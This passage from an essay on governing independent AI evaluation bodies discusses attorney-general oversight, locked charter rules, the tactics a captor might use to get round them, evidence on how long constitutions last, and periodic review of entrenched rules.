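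In American states, the attorney general supervises charities and can sue to protect their assets. When OpenAI, which a non-profit controlled, restructured its business in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose the plan. In return OpenAI made several commitments:

- The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, keeps the power to appoint and remove the directors of the business.
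- On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not the interests of shareholders.
- A safety committee of the foundation's board can require changes to a model or stop its release.
- The attorneys general get advance notice of significant changes in governance.

OpenAI's directors and shareholders can't cancel these commitments by voting, but the attorneys general who accepted them can agree to relax them. Fortune (2026) quoted a prediction that OpenAI might ask for this if its structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a reasonable price. Attorneys general are also elected politicians with other interests. California's, for example, welcomed OpenAI's commitment to stay in the state, which does nothing for safety.

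Evaluators such as METR and Transluce are non-profits, so an American evaluator may already have a state attorney general as a guardian of sorts. The attorney general can go to court, which a scientific academy usually can't. But the office oversees thousands of charities and may never notice a change in one evaluator's charter. A charter could therefore require the board to notify the attorney general 60 days before it changes a locked rule, and also to get the consent of a second guardian.

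### Locks in statutes and treaties

When a charter is set out in a statute, the board cannot amend it; only the legislature can. But most legislatures can repeal an ordinary law with a simple majority, so the protection depends on how reluctant the government is to do this in public.

A treaty is harder to change because other countries must agree, but a dissatisfied country can leave. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state withdraw on 90 days' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Losing a country that supplied 22% of the budget might harm a treaty-backed evaluator more than an amendment would. A treaty also takes years to negotiate, so errors in it are hard to fix.

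### Ways round a lock

The simplest way to defeat an entrenched provision is to amend the amendment clause first. Suppose the charter protects the right to publish with a six-vote rule but does not protect the rule itself. Five members could reduce the requirement to five votes and then abolish the right to publish. The amendment clause therefore has to require six votes for changes to itself as well.

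A captor can also change the number of voters. South Africa's constitution once allowed Parliament to remove mixed-race citizens in the Cape from the common electoral roll only by a two-thirds vote of both houses sitting together. The government didn't have the votes, so in 1955 it passed an ordinary law enlarging the Senate from 48 members to 89. It filled most of the seats with its supporters and got its two thirds the following year. On the invented board, a captor with five seats could add two more by ordinary vote and reach seven, so the number of seats belongs among the locked rules.

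Vacancies have a similar effect. Suppose three seats on a nine-seat body are empty. If the charter requires two thirds of the members in office, four votes are enough to change a locked rule. If it requires six votes regardless, all six remaining members have to agree, and any one of them can block a repair. A vacancy can also deprive a group of the majority that its full set of seats would give it. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the company before the share sale, when one of the trust's four seats on the board was vacant. A split between the trust's directors and the others would have been three against three, and Anthropic's chief executive had the deciding vote. The invented body already fills vacancies by lot, and that rule should itself be locked.

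A party that wants to capture the evaluator but can't amend its charter may withhold funding instead, as a funder of the Oversight Board could. The reserve and staggered commitments only delay the effect. The evaluator's own board might also try to use an ordinary vote to close it, merge it with another body or give away its assets, so the clause that entrenches its purpose should cover all three.

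Reinterpretation is harder to prevent, because the text doesn't change. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reports that experts think Anthropic's governance gives it wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. An evaluator's board could likewise leave the right to "publish findings" in the charter but decide that a one-page summary counts as a finding. Precise wording helps, but it goes out of date sooner. The charter could let the arbitration panel interpret locked rules, and let staff, assessed parties and the guardian bring questions to it. The panel might also stretch the rules, which is one reason for the periodic outside review of its rulings.

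An assessed party can sometimes change what the body has power over without amending the charter. The Oversight Board's decisions on individual posts bind Meta, but its advice on policy doesn't. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful conduct. It didn't need the Board's consent, though the Board later criticised the company for acting hastily. Company A could do something similar by moving its most dangerous work into a system that its access agreement doesn't cover. The agreement should therefore define the system by what it can do rather than by its product name.

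Finally, those who dislike an evaluator can found another. Company A could pay for a rival body of the same size for 20 years with the $400 million it stands to lose. No charter can forbid this, and the rival may be an improvement. The International Olympic Committee suspended its recognition of boxing's governing body in 2019 over its finances, governance and judging. National federations founded a replacement, World Boxing, in 2023, and the committee provisionally recognised it in 2025. A law or insurance policy that accepts scores should therefore set conditions for evaluators, such as public scores and binding appeals, instead of naming one evaluator. A lenient rival would fail these conditions, and a good one could take over if the first body were captured.

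### Amendment and survival in national constitutions

Evidence on how locked rules fare over the long run comes mainly from national constitutions. *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, by Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton (2009), studied constitutions written since 1789 and estimated that half of them last no more than 19 years. Constitutions tended to last longer if they were easier to amend, were more detailed, or gave more groups a part in making or enforcing them. The book argues that a constitution under pressure either adapts or gets replaced, and that a very rigid one can't adapt.

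For example, the Articles of Confederation, the first American constitution, required every state to approve an amendment. In 1782 Rhode Island alone rejected an import duty that would have given the national government an income. Five years later, reformers ignored the amendment rule and wrote a new constitution that would take effect once nine of the 13 states had ratified it.

But the finding is a correlation, and stable countries may find it easier to agree on amendments. The difficulty of amending a constitution is also hard to measure. Ginsburg and Melton's later paper, *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2015), found that a country's habits were a better predictor of how often it amended its constitution than the formal rule was. A board that revises its charter every few years may treat a six-vote rule as routine, while another might regard the same rule as untouchable.

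More importantly, a body can survive without staying independent. If Company A's friends amended the charter to give companies control over publication, the body might last for decades and would count as a success in a study of endurance. The research is a good reason not to lock everything or require unanimity, but a much weaker argument against locking six rules that a captor would want to change. Nobody appears to have studied how long assessment bodies' charters survive in the same way.

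### The founders' mistakes

A serious objection to entrenchment is that it protects mistakes as firmly as good rules. Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison in 1789 that the earth "belongs in usufruct to the living", and calculated that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years. Elkins and colleagues coincidentally found the same figure for the median lifespan of national constitutions.

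Events can overtake the instructions of a charitable trust's founder. When Beryl Buck died in 1975, she left shares then worth roughly $10 million to help people in Marin County, California. A takeover soon raised their value to more than $250 million. Marin was one of the richest counties in the country, and the foundation that managed the money asked a court for permission to spend some of it in poorer places nearby. In 1986 the court kept the restriction.

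The founders of an AI assessment body have even less reason to trust their foresight. Suppose they lock the 20-day timetable for publication, and within five years systems become so complicated that a company needs 40 days to check a draft. The body would then publish errors that the company could have corrected with more time. A party trying to capture the body might also use the risk of outdated rules as an excuse, since someone who wants to remove a protection can see almost any protection as an outdated mistake.

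The best response is to review the locked rules on a fixed schedule. Every eight years, for example, an outside reviewer could examine each rule, take evidence from assessed parties and users, and publish recommendations. For one year afterwards, the board could adopt a recommended change with five votes instead of the usual six, still with the guardian's consent. It couldn't use this easier procedure for its own proposals. A group with four seats that wanted to preserve a loophole could not then block a recommended repair.

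The old rule should stay in force if the board can't agree on a replacement. Under a sunset clause, a rule lapses unless the board renews it, so a captor could abolish the appeals panel by refusing to vote for renewal. Several American states keep their existing constitutions in force unless a replacement is approved. New York's voters decide every 20 years whether to call a constitutional convention, and when they voted no in 2017, the existing constitution remained in effect.

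A known review date also lets a captor prepare. Company A could spend years cultivating likely reviewers, so the charter should have two outside institutions choose the reviewer only a few months in advance, with the same conflict-of-interest checks as for assessors. Serious mistakes may also need correcting before the eight years are up. If the arbitration panel found that the same locked rule had produced a wrong or unfair result in three cases, the affected companies could ask the guardian to bring forward the review of that rule.

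Anthropic made its trust easier to change at first and harder later because it expected to learn from experience. An evaluator could do the same by requiring five votes and the guardian's consent for its first three years, and six votes afterwards. But a new evaluator has little money and few allies, which may make it easier to capture. Its founders could reduce this risk by limiting the trial period to untested rules, such as deadlines and the details of appeals, and locking its purpose and right to publish from the first day.
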